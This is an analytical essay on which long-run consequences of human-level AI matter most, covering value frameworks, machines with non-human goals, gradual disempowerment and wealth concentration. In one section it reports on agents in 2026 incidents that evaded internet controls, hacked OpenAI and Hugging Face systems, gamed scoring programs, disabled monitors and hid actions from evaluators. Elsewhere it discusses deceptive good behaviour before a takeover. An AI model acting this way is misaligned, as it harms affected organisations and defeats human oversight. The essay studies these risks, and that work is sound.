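# Which consequences of human-level machine intelligence matter most for the long-run future

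## What the question asks and how long-run importance is measured

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means machines that can do essentially every task a human can, and do it as well. Such machines could change how fast the economy grows, what people earn by working, who holds wealth and power, what kinds of minds exist, and how many of the world's decisions people still make for themselves. Most discussion of these changes is about the next few years or decades. Fewer writers consider the long-run future, meaning the centuries, millennia and longer spans after human-level AI arrives. They ask which of the changes would do most to determine how good the world is over that time.

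In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) picked out three changes. Growth would accelerate, probably at least tenfold; human wages would fall, probably to very low levels; and human values would no longer be the only values shaping the future. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, also from 2014, he argued that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences.

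Human-level AI in this full sense had not arrived by October 2026. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill took seriously the possibility that it was less than three years away. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Assadi treated it as a future event that people alive today may well see.

People in this debate can easily confuse three questions: which consequence would be the largest, which would last longest, and which would make work today most useful. A fall in wages could upset more lives than any other consequence of human-level AI and still make almost no difference after ten thousand years. The rules by which governments first divide territory beyond the solar system might concern almost nobody at the time and then hold for as long as anyone lives there. A change could also be both enormous and permanent but leave nothing useful to do, because it will happen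 whatever anyone tries or because enough people are already working on it.

Comparing a change that lasts a decade with one that lasts a million years requires a way to add up value over time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses a graph in which the height of the curve is the value of humanity's situation at a given moment and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. This method assumes that value can be at least roughly added up and that each part of it can be assigned to a particular time. Ord also doesn't count a benefit for less merely because it comes later. With a discount of 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away would count for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, and the long-run future would add almost nothing to the total. Someone who thinks that rights or unbreakable rules matter apart from results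 can accept Ord's arithmetic and still deny that it settles what to do.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split long-run value into factors. They start from a "feature" of the world, by which they mean any source of value or disvalue. Their examples are a particular headache, the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards and the future existence of human civilisation. A feature's significance is the average value it adds per unit of time. Its persistence is how long it lasts once something has brought it about. Significance times persistence gives the value of the feature. An event deserves credit only for the part that would have been missing without it, so MacAskill and colleagues add contingency, the share of the feature's duration that is due to the event:

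value of the event = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose a reform adds 2 units of value a year and lasts 1,000 years. If nobody else would have made it, its contingency is 1, and the decision to make it is worth 2 × 1,000 × 1 = 2,000 units. If somebody else would have made the same reform a century later, the decision accounts for only 100 of the 1,000 years, so the contingency is 0.1 and the decision is worth 200 units.

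Because the factors multiply, one very small factor can offset two large ones. The QWERTY layout has lasted since the 1870s, and its contingency is probably high, since typing does not require that particular order of letters, but its significance is tiny. Farming reshaped human life more than almost any other change, but its contingency is low. As Ord notes, it arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so if one group of early farmers had never planted anything, others would have.

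MacAskill and colleagues present the product as a heuristic that they can relate to a more formal theory, and they accept that other breakdowns will suit some events better. For human-level AI, the inputs are guesses, because nobody can observe persistence over a million years and contingency depends on what would have happened otherwise. Separating the factors still helps to locate disagreements. Two people who rank the consequences of AI differently may agree on how much each consequence matters per year and differ only on how long it would last.

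### Speed-ups and trajectory changes

A speed-up makes the same future arrive sooner, whereas a trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the world is at each later time. For example, if manufacturers had brought the typewriter to market five years earlier, offices would have had typed letters five years sooner, but the present would look much as it does. A different choice of keyboard layout, however, might still affect how people type a century and a half later, which would make it a trajectory change, though one of almost no importance.

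The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) used this distinction in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* to sort the benefits of doing good. Curing a child's blindness has a "proximate" benefit, the fairly predictable one that people usually have in mind. It may also speed up development very slightly, for instance by helping the child's country grow. And it may cause a trajectory change by altering the path that development takes. Beckstead's extreme example of such a change is preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

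Ord's graph shows why the distinction matters so much over long spans. Moving the whole curve a little to the left, so that everything happens earlier, gains roughly

(value per year at the end − value per year now) × length of the advance

The gain from bringing everything forward by one year does not depend on how long the future lasts, while the gain from a lasting improvement of fixed size grows in proportion to that length. If the future lasts a million years and its final year is ten times as good as the present one, a one-year advance gains nine times the present year's value. An improvement worth 1% of the present year's value, sustained every year, gains 10,000 times that value. If the future lasts a billion years instead, with an equally good final year, the one-year advance still gains nine times the present year's value, but the lasting improvement gains 10 million times that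 value.

The calculation of an advance's value also assumes that something beyond human control, such as the sun burning out, determines when the future ends. If humanity's own technology causes the end, speeding up progress also brings the end forward. In Ord's simplest model, the only effect is then the loss of a year at the world's present level of value. He adds that the result could become positive again if the advance lets humanity skip a year's worth of risk.

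Ord calls bringing the future forward an "advancement", and keeps "speed-up" for permanently faster progress, as when a society achieves in 100 years what would have taken it 101. He suspects that many apparent speed-ups were bound to happen eventually, in which case whoever caused them only brought them forward. He thinks this is probably true of farming, but is less sure about the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once.

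Human-level AI may also be a speed-up rather than a trajectory change. If someone will eventually build it, building it a year earlier only brings its consequences forward, however vast they are. A trajectory change has to come from some lasting feature of its arrival that could have gone differently, such as the machines' goals or who controls them.

### Neglectedness and tractability

A consequence can be very important without being the best thing to work on. People who compare problems professionally, mostly in philanthropy and research, usually consider importance (also called scale), neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness is how little money and labour already go to a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. The usual formal version multiplies the value of solving 1% of the problem, the percentage solved by a 1% increase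 in resources, and the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. The percentages cancel, leaving the value of one more dollar. MacAskill and colleagues explain how to combine this scheme with their own, whose three factors help estimate importance.

Neglectedness is a factor because early work on a problem tends to achieve more than later work. Adding one person increases the total effort by 10% if ten people already work on the problem, but by only 0.01% if ten thousand do.

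MacAskill argues that tractability varies less from problem to problem than importance and neglectedness do. His figures fit a simple model in which each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem, about a tenth in an ordinary case. If a problem were ten times less tractable, solving a tenth of it would take ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in resources. If it were ten times more tractable, a single doubling would nearly solve it, and large neglected problems of that kind must be rare. So most problems on which anyone can make progress should differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about a hundred.

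This is a reasonable rule of thumb for research. It is less convincing for politics, where people may resist the effort and ten doublings of it may achieve nothing. MacAskill himself gives the reason for doubt. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but legal rights for digital minds (computer-based minds whose welfare may matter morally) would require persuading legislators, and perhaps many governments, against the interests of people who profit from the lack of such rights. Neglect also isn't always an opportunity, since a problem may be neglected because few people can be persuaded to care about it.

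### Avoiding catastrophe and improving what follows

Preventing extinction and improving a future that would have happened anyway both change the total value of the future, and a single action can do one at the expense of the other. MacAskill and Assadi give a formula that keeps the two effects apart. Let Px be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes action x, and Kx the expected value of the future if one takes that action and no catastrophe happens. Let Pb and Kb be the same quantities for a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. Counting a future after catastrophe as zero, the action changes expected value by PxKx − PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb turns this into

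(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The left term, which MacAskill and Assadi call existential impact, is the value that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The right term, which they call trajectory impact, is the value that comes from making a surviving world better or worse. Beckstead uses "trajectory" more broadly and counts averting a catastrophe as a trajectory change too.

One example is an imagined future in which advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. Governments must decide whether to form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world becomes very hard to reverse. These changes would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future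 times.

If the full value of the future is 1 and we ignore every other catastrophe, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Forming the government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, even though it eliminates the risk of extinction. Anyone who followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe would still choose to form it.

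MacAskill and Assadi stipulate these numbers for the sake of argument, and the conclusion depends on them. If the loss stays at 5%, the world government becomes the better choice once the risk it removes exceeds 5%. How long the loss lasts matters even more. If the authoritarian controls ended after the first thousandth of the future, and value were spread evenly over time, the loss would shrink from 0.05 to 0.00005 and the case for the government would be overwhelming. The example shows that a modest permanent loss can outweigh a small cut in the risk of extinction, but not that any real institution could cause such a loss.

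The two terms can also be linked because, as MacAskill points out, a world that somebody has to save is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future, given survival, is worth 19% of the best feasible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The average value across the two cases is 10%. But a person who averts a catastrophe has a 95% chance of having done so in the badly run world, so the future they rescue is worth only 1.9% on average. Valuing the rescue at 10% would overstate it about fivefold. The formula accounts for this through Kx, which falls as more badly run worlds survive.

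### Five positions

People who accept most of this arithmetic still disagree about the inputs. Some think the most important consequence is a change on Christiano's list, the arrival of machines with values other than human ones, because those values could shape everything that follows. Others think the distribution of power among people matters most, since obedient machines would still follow some people's orders, and an early advantage might never wear off. A third group puts faster growth first, which requires that growth do more than bring the same future forward or that an earlier arrival be worth more than Ord's sums suggest. MacAskill and Assadi lean towards spreading attention over several consequences, including the values of the first human-level systems, the legal standing of digital minds and the division of resources in space. Some people would put other priorities, such as preventing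 engineered pandemics, ahead of all the consequences of human-level AI.

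## The view that machines with other values matter most

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, published in August 2014, Christiano described three changes that human-level AI could bring: faster growth, falling wages, and machines shaping the world according to goals that people don't share. He gave human-level AI more than a one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime. He thought the change in goals mattered most for the long run. He considered the first two changes relatively likely and expected their net effect on human welfare to be large and positive. He thought the change in goals was more speculative and probably bad, but also easier to prevent.

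### Why the least certain change ranks highest

Christiano gave his reasons briefly and without calculations, but the distinction between speed-ups and trajectory changes helps to reconstruct them. He expected growth so fast that four years could bring more change than the last 200 had. Holding it back would take more coordination than the world has ever managed, and would leave living people much poorer than they could be. He pointed out that governments already struggle with environmental problems, where the sacrifices are smaller and the harms clearer. If fast growth will come no matter who builds the machines, causing it a few years earlier is mostly a speed-up.

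The loss of wages looks similar. Once machines do every job as well as people can, employers will keep hiring people for most work only if a law or an agreement requires it. Christiano saw little point in creating unnecessary work, and he hoped that people would stay rich by owning some of the machines. Both forecasts may be wrong, but if they are right, people will have little to decide about either change.

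The goals that will guide automated decisions are far less settled. Machines might serve human interests, share human values or hold other values worth having. They might also push society in directions that people find uninteresting or bad. A lasting difference in the machines' goals would therefore be a trajectory change. Christiano also thought that regulation to prevent the bad outcomes would reduce welfare much less than regulation to stop growth or protect wages, and that researchers could help by coordinating among themselves.

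Christiano's doubt about whether machines will end up with such goals is therefore part of the reason for working on the problem. Suppose a campaign cannot change the 99% chance that growth will soar, but could cut the chance of a worthless machine-run future from 20% to 19%. Its expected gain would be 1% of the difference in value between a good long-run future and a worthless one. These numbers are invented, however, and Christiano admitted that his argument about goals rests on speculative abstractions. If those abstractions misdescribe how societies work, the campaign may be reducing a risk that never existed.

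### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts by contrasting goal-directed effort with everything else that changes the world. Asteroids strike, tectonic plates shift and bottles pile up in landfills, but these processes push the world in more or less random directions. People want particular things and keep working towards them. Someone who wants a building to stand will repair it after each storm, so over a century their wish to keep it may have more effect than any of the storms. Christiano thought such effort had come to matter more as human abilities grew, and he expected this to continue.

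Until now, nearly all of that effort has been human. Christiano took this as a reason for optimism, because it suggests that if humanity survives, the world should end up roughly as people want it to. He meant human preferences broadly, including a desire for a diverse future and concern for other life. The premise is probably too strong. Billions of goal-directed acts caused climate change, for example, though nobody aimed at it and hardly anyone wanted it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nothing except people has steadily pushed the world towards a goal, so people have had no rival when they tried to correct their mistakes.

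Organisations are a partial exception. An organisation can pursue a mission that no human shares, and Christiano imagined one that campaigns for new laws, develops technology and influences which other organisations come to exist. It would be surprising to find PepsiCo, his example, controlling 30% of the world's resources and using them for a corporate mission of no interest to any human. PepsiCo can't easily do this today, because it consists of people and the law makes them act in the interest of other people.

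If machines ran PepsiCo, its staff would no longer be there to object. If the company's only goal were profit, it might still do useful things, since it would have to sell products that somebody wants, but the profit would have no value in itself. Governments could require such firms to seek profit only where this benefits people. Christiano thought this sounded complicated and made no confident prediction either way.

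He also doubted that people could keep managing everything themselves. If 7 billion people oversee the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, each person is responsible for 1,000 of them, or 10,000 if there are 70 trillion. Nobody can review every decision 1,000 skilled workers make, so people would have to appoint machines as managers. That does not by itself mean losing control. If each manager oversees ten subordinates, a person needs three levels below them to direct 1,000 workers and four to direct 10,000, so a tenfold increase in workers adds only one level.

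The number of machines is therefore less of a threat than it first appears, provided that the intermediate machines faithfully pass on what the person wants. Christiano was also concerned that machines would plan and decide better than people by a widening margin. He expected machines that people leave alone to outperform and outnumber those they manage closely. An owner who insisted on approving every decision would lose business to one who didn't.

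None of this would matter much if the machines had worthwhile goals. Christiano described a mundane way they might end up with worthless ones. Designers choose targets that are easy to specify and useful at the time, such as profit, and later generations of machines go on maximising them after they have stopped being useful. He looked forward to a world in which nobody has to work, but said he would be sad if it turned out like this. How bad this outcome would be depends on what the machines valued and whether they had experiences of their own.

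Finally, Christiano expected few people to do anything about it. He thought most people do not much care whether the holders of resources share their long-term values. Machines could also argue, plausibly and persuasively, that they deserve the same moral standing as people. An increasingly cosmopolitan society would then hesitate to take resources from machines or deny them rights because of what they value.

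This last premise is in tension with his claim that coordination could prevent the outcome. Both can be true if prevention takes little effort but hardly anyone asks for it, as with a vaccine against a disease that nobody fears. The problem would then be neglected, but this neglect would be an opportunity only if people could be persuaded to care.

### Abrupt takeover and slow loss of influence

Christiano did not expect any of these changes to happen suddenly. The best-known accounts of AI takeover, in which humans lose control of the world to AI systems whether or not humans survive, describe faster change. In *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, Nick Bostrom considered a machine that far outperforms people at planning and research and gains a lead nobody can challenge. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so such a machine could have a reason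 to take control whatever its final goal was. It could also behave well while it was weak, because people would shut down or retrain a machine that openly resisted them. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of how the machine would act once nobody could stop it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, described how people could lose influence over society through "gradual disempowerment", without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a machine that plots against anyone. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. Even a government that ignores its voters needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so has some reason to keep them alive and healthy. AI that replaces human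 labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence.

In the economy, firms would replace their employees first and later the people who make decisions. In culture, machines would produce more and more of what people read, watch and believe. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children used to die out, but one sustained by machines could survive. In politics, officials would rely on machines to advise on, write and carry out laws, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' labour would have less reason to listen to them. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another. For example, if people came to admire handing decisions over to machines, legislators would find it easier to permit more of it.

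This process could start well before machines can work without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, describes an intermediate stage in which people working alone compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams worked faster, employers would choose them even if the assistants pushed their work away from the values people would have expressed by themselves. More and more of the important work in the economy and in culture would then depart from human values, even though humans still approved it.

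Christiano thought the world suits people because human goals shaped it, and he worried that machines would acquire worthless goals. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also suits people because they are useful. If they are right, people could lose their influence even if every machine did what its operator asked, because the institutions that operate the machines would no longer need people.

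For the long run, it matters whether people could get back the influence they lose to machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's path and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. A parliament that lets machines draft every law has not lost control for good if it can still reject the drafts, replace the machines and change the arrangement. An argument for permanent disempowerment therefore has to show more than that people will hand over many decisions; it also has to show that they would have no realistic way to regain their influence.

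### Would everyone lose influence?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that this would cause them to lose economic power. It argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines do earn wages, firms can quickly build more of them, and the competition could push those wages down to little more than the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax whatever was left. Because people would still hold the money, they would decide which cultural products succeeded, even if machines made all of them. Most people might own very little, but a few humans would still hold power.

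The critic makes a similar point about the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that, if the technical problem of alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend). The critic made this rough estimate after a couple of days with the paper, without using a model. The critic also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned machines could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

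Defenders of the gradual account reply that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over how the government spends it. Machines could similarly collect income in the name of human owners. The defenders also doubt that consumers can keep culture in check, because culture shapes what consumers want. And they ask whose instructions a government's AI would follow. If it served the president personally, a republic would have turned into a dictatorship, but if it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had no real power to change.

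The comparison with kings also weakens the gradual account. English kings lost power partly by delegating it, but Parliament's supporters also executed one king, and others gave up powers under the threat of rebellion. Leaders who saw machines taking their power might fight back in ways that the gradual account leaves out. But a ruler might instead accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting machines take over afterwards, and each ruler who took such a deal would put pressure on competitors to do the same.

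Much of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Suppose it means that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. The defenders think gradual disempowerment could still happen in that case, while the critic is much less worried. The critic adds that moderate misalignment might not last, because developers would put many capable machines to work on removing it. That is plausible only if developers use the solutions those machines find, and competition may stop them from doing so if safer systems perform worse.

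The critic's case is much more convincing against the claim that every human would lose influence than against the claim that most people would. Christiano's ranking depends on the first claim, because if a few hundred people kept real control of obedient machines, human values would still shape the future, though only the values of those few people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual accounts leave out resistance. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes the loss of influence worse. Jedlička thinks people would organise, and that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. This is also a reason to doubt Christiano's forecast that few people would act. But a slow shift of decisions to software that works well may never give anybody a reason to organise, whereas workers who lose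 their jobs in one year can organise against their employer.

### Whether current systems keep to their intended goals

In 2014 nobody could test these arguments on systems with much independence. By late 2026 companies were using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some had gone well beyond what anyone had authorised. The most serious case came in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at the AI company OpenAI. According to the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

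Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents were involved in the wider episode and described long efforts to make the test's scoring program accept answers the agents had obtained by cheating.

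Training may have encouraged this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI attributed the models' actions to attempts to complete the tests. It also found that agents in an earlier training run had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some had received rewards after doing so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, has described the general mechanism, in which a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it anyway and so makes it more likely the next time.

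If this explanation is right, the incident resembles on a small scale what Christiano feared. The developers wanted skilled agents but rewarded a score, because a score is easy to compute, and training strengthened behaviour that raised it. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's essay that calls the attack a major warning shot, offers a similarly simple explanation, which is that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and hiding information helped. The causes are still uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside researchers to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

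The problem affects more than one developer. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports on a British evaluation in which agents running on models from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

The older fear that human values are complex and hard to specify now looks less serious. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues at length that they are, and MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called them "very difficult to pin down". These writers had in mind a designer who must write the machine's goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every possible state of the world. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they often recognise what the person giving an instruction would and wouldn't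 want without anyone having to write such a rule.

The agents' messages from July are evidence of this. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes an agent that described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope". Some agents refused to take part and called it unethical to target the company, but others carried on. Financiarul describes a similar pattern in cases from June. One model used a cryptocurrency wallet it had found during a task, after questioning in writing whether it had permission. Another downloaded hospital data without authorisation, although it had repeatedly questioned in its notes whether this was ethical.

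These cases weaken one reason for thinking that machines will have worthless goals, which is that nobody could explain to them what people value. They do not weaken another reason, which is that a system can describe its users' wishes correctly and still act against them if training has rewarded something else. They also count against relying too heavily on AI advisers to warn leaders truthfully and in time, since in one of the June cases the model did not tell the evaluators what it had done.

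The incidents are a poor guide to whether AI will take over. The July attack happened during tests of hacking ability under reduced safeguards, and a list of failures doesn't show how often agents followed their instructions. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reported that, for two more cases in October, OpenAI had not yet worked out whether its models were following instructions overzealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. An agent that cheats to finish a test may have no goals for the world beyond that test. Christiano's argument depends on AI having goals that persist and guide large decisions for a very long time, and the incidents provide little evidence of such goals.

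They do bear on his doubts about human management, because developers already use machines to check other machines. In the hospital case, a second AI model graded the answers and did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. In a case from October, according to Financiarul, the model doing the automated checking tried to upload fraudulent reports of an evaluation's results. People were also slow to notice. OpenAI did not discover three of the four June cases it published that month until August or September.

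## The view that the distribution of power among people matters most

If developers learn to build machines that reliably follow orders, very few people may end up giving those orders. The view that this matters most has an economic version, in which whoever owns capital when the machines arrive keeps a share of the world's wealth indefinitely, and a political version, in which a small group or a single country takes control and nobody can remove it.

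### Why an early share of wealth might last

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. Christiano thought human-level AI could change this. In "Machine intelligence and capital accumulation" (May 2014), he explained why using a model he called naive. In the model, people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls a factory controls what it makes, including parts for the next factory. If every owner invested everything, the world would grow richer while each owner's share stayed the same. But if some owners spend part of their returns, their share shrinks, and the most patient owners gradually come to hold nearly everything, after which the distribution stops changing.

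An example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose capital returns 10% a year, and one owner, who has 1% of it, reinvests every return. The owners of the other 99% spend half their returns and reinvest the rest, so their capital grows at 5%. After t years, the ratio of the patient owner's capital to everyone else's is

(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^t

This ratio reaches 1 at t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 years. By then the patient owner's capital has grown about 12,500-fold and everyone else's about 125-fold, and the patient owner holds half of the total. After another 99 years the patient owner holds 99%.

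In this model, the starting shares of patient owners have a permanent effect. If two people reinvest everything and start with 1% and 2% of the world's capital, they end up with about a third and two thirds of it. However, Christiano was more interested in which values the world's resources would end up serving than in who would own them. These questions differ because a person or a company can serve several conflicting values at once.

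Nothing like this has happened so far. Christiano's explanation was that people are the world's most important resource, and no owner controls the next generation of people. If 1% of people share somebody's values today, the share among their grandchildren could be quite different, because values also depend on human nature and chance events in each person's life. But owners of machines could probably choose the values of each new generation of machines.

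Wages also limit how much owners gain from their capital. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most output goes to workers. If machines did all the work, the same person would own about 1% of the machines and receive about 1% of the output. Owners also die and have to leave their property to heirs or managers whose goals differ slightly from theirs. A machine manager could share its owner's goals exactly, and copies of it could stay in charge indefinitely.

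Governments are another obstacle, because they tax large fortunes and sometimes confiscate them. Christiano thought machines might win political representation, since they could argue as persuasively as people and seem as sympathetic. If 1% of the machines shared an owner's values, those values would then have 1% of the representation, and he saw no particular reason for politics to reduce that share. This is the weakest step in the argument, because human voters would have to let owners gain votes in proportion to the machines they build, or be unable to stop them. Even then, the other 99% of the machines could vote to take the owner's property.

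Christiano also considered random losses. If a storm destroys 1% of everything each year, every owner's wealth grows more slowly. If other people pick up what an owner loses, looking for such windfalls is a business, and a large owner can buy a proportional share of it. He concluded there was a good chance the naive model would describe a world with human-level AI, but he called the long-lasting effect on influence "plausible though very far from certain".

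### Inequality when capital can do all the work

Trammell and Patel (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more and earn higher returns than other people, so inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital was of little use without more workers to use it. As capital accumulated, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. If robots can do the work instead, returns need not fall, and the owners' share of total income could rise towards 100%.

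Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel use figures of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. Company shares are even more concentrated. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Poorer families who own anything often own a house, and a cheap house would contribute almost nothing to an automated economy.

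Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return and avoided any sudden loss. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel don't expect the coefficient to settle, because some people will save more than others, and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors.

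To win the largest share, people would have to take the right amount of risk as well as save, because those who take too little fall behind and those who take too much eventually go bust. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on each investment, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything. Trammell and Patel expect the future's wealth to belong to people who start rich, save patiently, take about this much risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing.

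They expect inequality between countries to last too. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because imported equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. If production no longer needs workers, poor countries would lose this way of catching up. Relative incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to each country's initial capital per person.

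Their main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would also tax large inheritances heavily and subsidise small ones. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, so a tax on bequests should reduce saving by less than a tax on living people's capital would. The capital tax would have to be worldwide because investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could respond to a tax rise in one by reinvesting all returns in the other. With returns of 5% a year, the second country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. With returns of 100% a year, this would take less than a year.

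Trammell and Patel's forecast explicitly assumes that machines can produce a close substitute for every good and service, that capital becomes abundant, and that governments redistribute little. In *Dos Capital*, a response to their essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the forecast also relies on unstated assumptions that humans will survive, go on owning most capital, control their own investments and have their property rights respected, including rights to whole galaxies. He accepts that extreme inequality follows from all these premises together, but he doesn't expect them all to be true.

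### Taxes, expropriation and heirs

In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions whether workers' share of income would fall to nothing. He argues that, unless machines can replace workers perfectly, this would require capital to keep growing without limit. Savers will keep investing only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Fast progress raises the required return because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want another 3%, the return must stay above 33% no matter how many machines already exist. If it falls below that, accumulation stops, and the owners' share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

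This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecast, but it doesn't remove Christiano's worry. Albrecht measures inequality by the split between workers and owners, which he admits is a big assumption, and says little about how the owners' share is distributed among them. Suppose returns settle at 3% after depreciation. People who need a 5% return to postpone spending would sell their capital, and people content with 3% would buy it. The most patient owners could then end up with nearly all the capital, even though the total had stopped growing.

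Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. While people still earn wages, a tax on capital leads savers to build fewer machines, and wages fall because each worker has less equipment. An agreement among all governments would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but owners could still spend it instead of investing it. The objection is weaker once wages are a small part of most people's income, because governments could then pass the revenue directly to citizens.

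The worked example shows why the tax rates would have to rise with wealth. If governments take half of everyone's returns and nobody invests the revenue, the patient owner's capital grows at 5% and everyone else's at 2.5%. The patient owner still reaches half of the total, but after about 191 years instead of 99. If only the patient owner pays the tax, everyone's capital grows at 5% and the shares stay the same.

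*Dos Capital* describes a reply from the economist Tom Holden, who would tax consumption instead because he thinks what people consume matters more than what they own. In a note added later, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone equally, would not discourage saving in an economy driven by capital. But ownership could still become completely concentrated. Albrecht credits Basil Halperin with another suggestion, which is to tax something that owners cannot produce more of, such as land. Trammell and Patel favour such taxes but point out that only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, so for a long time a tax on them could not raise enough to limit inequality.

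Mowshowitz doesn't mind if someone else owns a galaxy, as long as he and the people he loves can live very long and comfortable lives. In such a rich world, a small tax would provide that. He is probably right about comfort, but for the long-run future it matters who decides what happens in the galaxies. Holden's tax could give everyone a good income and still leave nearly all of those decisions to a few owners.

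Owners may not be able to keep what they legally own. Mowshowitz expects that a democracy with real control over its economy would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes, and that if democracy ended, the new rulers would decide who kept what. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who points out that property rights have not historically survived changes this large. If they are right, shares bought before the transition will have little effect on who holds power afterward unless their owners can also defend them.

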